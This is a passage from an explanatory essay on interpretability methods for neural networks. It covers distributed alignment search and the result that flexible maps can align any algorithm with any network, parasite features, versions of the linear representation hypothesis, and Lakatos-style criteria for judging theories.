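3. Replace the coordinates that stand for the chosen variable in the first with their values from the second.
4. Undo φ and let the network finish.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap. In DAS, the method at issue in the dispute about dormant directions, φ is a rotation trained to maximise this agreement.

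Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
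- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, the activations always identify the exact input the network received. A flexible enough map can then act as a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, it can send the swapped activations to a point from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such a point exists. The perfect score is therefore no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

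An existence proof does not show that anyone could find such a map by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible networks as maps for Pythia language models performing the IOI task. Their algorithm for the task has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Juana and Kristi… Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi… Kristi gave it to"). The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

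The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they can't do the task. Yet the maps reached about 100% accuracy on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. A random network still carries information about its input, and the map had apparently learned to do the rest of the computation.

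The maps passed on new prompts made from familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the prompts contained names that hadn't occurred in the maps' training. Testing on unfamiliar names separates the two explanations of a perfect score. If the network has a variable for the order of the names, the map should work for Priya and Tom as well as for Juana and Kristi, whereas a lookup table should fail.

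Flexible maps also erased a distinction that simpler ones had revealed. In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were alike in being equal or unequal:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

With linear maps, the two algorithms that compute such equalities as intermediate steps fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the variables were. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. A third algorithm, which copies x₁ and computes everything else at the end, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute the third algorithm's result to maps that were too small.

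### Restricting the maps

Philosophers will recognise the problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Searle's example was that the wall behind him runs a word processor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the new theorem as a stronger version of their argument and accepts it. In this view, a network does implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but most of these implementations explain nothing. (It also describes the maps as too hard to learn in practice, which was true for the third algorithm but not for the other two.)

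A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work with arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. If the child can tell up from down but still fails with arrows, the earlier success came from a narrower method. The same standard rules out the maps that fail on new names in the indirect object identification (IOI) experiments.

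Another reply is to restrict the maps before testing. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only once training was complete. The linear test can therefore fail when the algorithm is absent, so passing it is informative. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but could not formalize the argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned some of the task too.

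Even a linear map can connect variables that are unconnected in the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but has no connection to anything later in the model. The neuron's activation, the gender coordinate, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. A second coordinate determines the verb, with the model writing "is" when this coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive.

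| | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | is |
| First sentence, patched from the second along the diagonal | 0 | 2 | are |

The diagonal direction mixes the two coordinates equally, so patching along it turns the difference of 6 in gender into a change of 3 in each coordinate. The patch makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural. In this example, changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt refutes that claim, because the verb doesn't change. A false account of how the model reaches its answer internally would be harder to expose if it were consistent with the model's ordinary answers. The model normally uses the second coordinate, unlike the dormant unit in the three-unit network, so checking for unusual activity might not help.

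Sutter and colleagues report finding such parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that agreement under corresponding interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

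### Do models represent concepts as directions?

Linear maps are a sensible restriction only if models represent concepts linearly. The claim that they do, called the linear representation hypothesis, is one of the broadest theories in interpretability, and many of the field's tools assume it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE already assumes that features are linear and rarely active. An SAE describes activations as sums of directions however the model represents concepts, so getting directions from it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

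Researchers state the hypothesis in several ways, and some of these exclude much more than others.

| Version | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Models represent concepts linearly. | Nothing, until someone defines "concept" and "linearly" |
| Some concepts have a direction. | Only a failure to find a direction for any concept in any model |
| Every concept has a single direction of its own. | One concept that needs two or more dimensions |
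| Every concept has its own linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). | A concept that no subspace separates from the others, but only if the claim limits the number of dimensions |

The limit in the last row matters because the whole activation space is also a linear subspace. Without a limit, a researcher could always add dimensions until the concept fitted.

The evidence can be too easy to obtain as well. Suppose a researcher labels some texts as containing a concept or not, and a linear probe separates the two groups perfectly. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible ways of dividing a set of points into two groups a flat boundary can produce. For vectors of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, and points in no special arrangement, his formula gives these results:

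| Number of texts | Share of all possible labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 769 | 100% |
| 1,475 | about 95% |
| 1,604 | about 5% |
| 2,000 | practically 0% |

With 769 texts, the researcher could label them by tossing a coin and still find a perfect probe. Fewer than 150 extra texts turn a test that allows 95% of the possible labellings into one that allows 5%. Accuracy on new texts is a better measure than a perfect fit, because coin-toss labels can't be predicted. (As the probes on untrained BERT showed, even that doesn't establish that training produced the representation.)

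There are several counterexamples to the version with a single direction per concept. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", found that language models place the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. They intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, as in the networks that add modulo 59. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that some language models represent numbers on a helix, which needs more than two.

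Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported a different kind of counterexample in 2024. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at its own scale, so some tokens contributed much more to the activations than others. No set of separate subspaces would isolate the positions. Larger networks trained on the same task had linear representations.

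Proponents responded in different ways. Engels and colleagues kept the idea that models add features together, but allowed a feature to have more than one dimension. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argued in 2024 that linearity had never been about the number of dimensions. In their account, a representation is linear if the model combines concepts by adding their vectors and represents a stronger concept with a longer vector. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, coauthored the study of recurrent networks, which presents its result as refuting the claim that networks learn only linear representations.

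Olah and Jermyn's version accommodates the circles, so it is weaker than the claim that every concept has one direction. But it still makes a testable prediction. If length expresses intensity, making a vector longer should strengthen the concept without turning it into a different one. The small recurrent networks violate this version because the scale determines which position a token belongs to. A proponent could still restrict the hypothesis to large transformers. To do more than protect the hypothesis from this counterexample, that restriction should come with a prediction, such as how large a network must be before the non-linear solution disappears.

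### The case for theories that nobody tests directly

Popper's critics pointed out that scientists don't abandon a successful theory whenever a prediction fails. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked with Popper, proposed judging a whole research programme instead. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws, surrounded by other assumptions, such as how many planets there are. When a prediction fails, scientists change those assumptions and keep the core. This is reasonable as long as the programme keeps predicting new facts. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to correctly predict that a comet would return around 1758.

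Lakatos called a programme degenerating if it only explains results after they are known. "What really counts are dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions", he said in a 1973 broadcast. His friend Paul Feyerabend criticised this account because a degenerating programme may recover, and Lakatos gave no time limit after which scientists ought to give up on it.

Neuroscientists have debated the same issue. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, four researchers discuss ideas such as the free energy principle, according to which the brain always acts to reduce a measure related to surprise. One worry was that such ideas have so many free parameters that some version will fit any result. Cian O'Donnell suggested that a general principle may be impossible to refute but becomes refutable once someone builds it into a specific model. David Barack preferred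 to call such principles frameworks, which supply concepts and suggest experiments, rather than theories. He didn't mind a framework being untestable as long as it came with a part that made testable predictions.

Stephanie Palmer described how she learned to test a result against the obvious alternative explanation. Her group calculated the most that cells in the retina could signal about the near future, measured real cells, and found that they came close to the limit. Reviewers were hostile. She then tested whether a standard model of these cells would do equally well on the same stimuli, which would have meant that the result followed from what was already known. The model fell short of the limit, which ruled out that explanation, and the work became much easier to publish.

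Mechanistic interpretability also has a hard core. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require each explanation to be falsifiable, but they also state a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Failing to understand one network doesn't refute this conjecture, because a better method might succeed. They argue that the project would be hopeless without it, which is a good reason to proceed as if the conjecture were true but isn't evidence that it is.

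The loosest version of the linear representation hypothesis is also best treated as a framework. It has led to SAEs, linear probes and DAS, which researchers have used to make many specific claims that could fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well models would do on unfamiliar variants of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Such successes are a reason to keep using the framework, but they support the specific claims more than the framework, because the failure of those claims probably wouldn't have refuted it.

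Vilas and colleagues use speech research to show how a framework can guide the search for a mechanism. Theorists had long assumed that the brain must cut continuous speech into segments. This assumption led neuroscientists to study the rhythms of large groups of neurons instead of the wiring of individual circuits, which proved productive. The general idea did not have to be refutable by itself, because neuroscientists used it to decide what to study.

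### Questions to put to any theory

Four questions help to separate a theory that has survived hard tests from one that would fit anything:

1. What did it forbid?
2. Who tried to break it?
3. What did its supporters change afterwards?
4. Does it beat a named rival on new cases?

The table applies them to two claims that both had excellent scores. One is that Network A, the modular-addition network with constant attention, uses the pizza algorithm. The other, based on a perfect score from a flexible map, is that an untrained language model implements the ABAB–ABBA algorithm.

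| Question | Pizza algorithm in Network A | Algorithm in an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| What did it forbid? | A correct logit that doesn't depend on the distance between the inputs | Almost nothing, as long as the test used familiar names |
| Who tried to break it? | Its authors, and another group that re-examined the published network | Sutter and colleagues, with new names |
| What changed afterwards? | Nothing for this network, though a similar one needed an extra term | The claim failed, and the test needs new names or simpler maps |
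| Does it beat a rival? | Yes, it explains about 99% of the variance in the logits, against about 75% for the clock | No, a lookup table predicts the failure on new names and the algorithm does not |

The first question should come before the others, because if a theory rules nothing out, even many failed attempts to refute it are no evidence for it. The last question is the one researchers most often leave unanswered, because answering it requires a rival theory developed well enough to make its own predictions.
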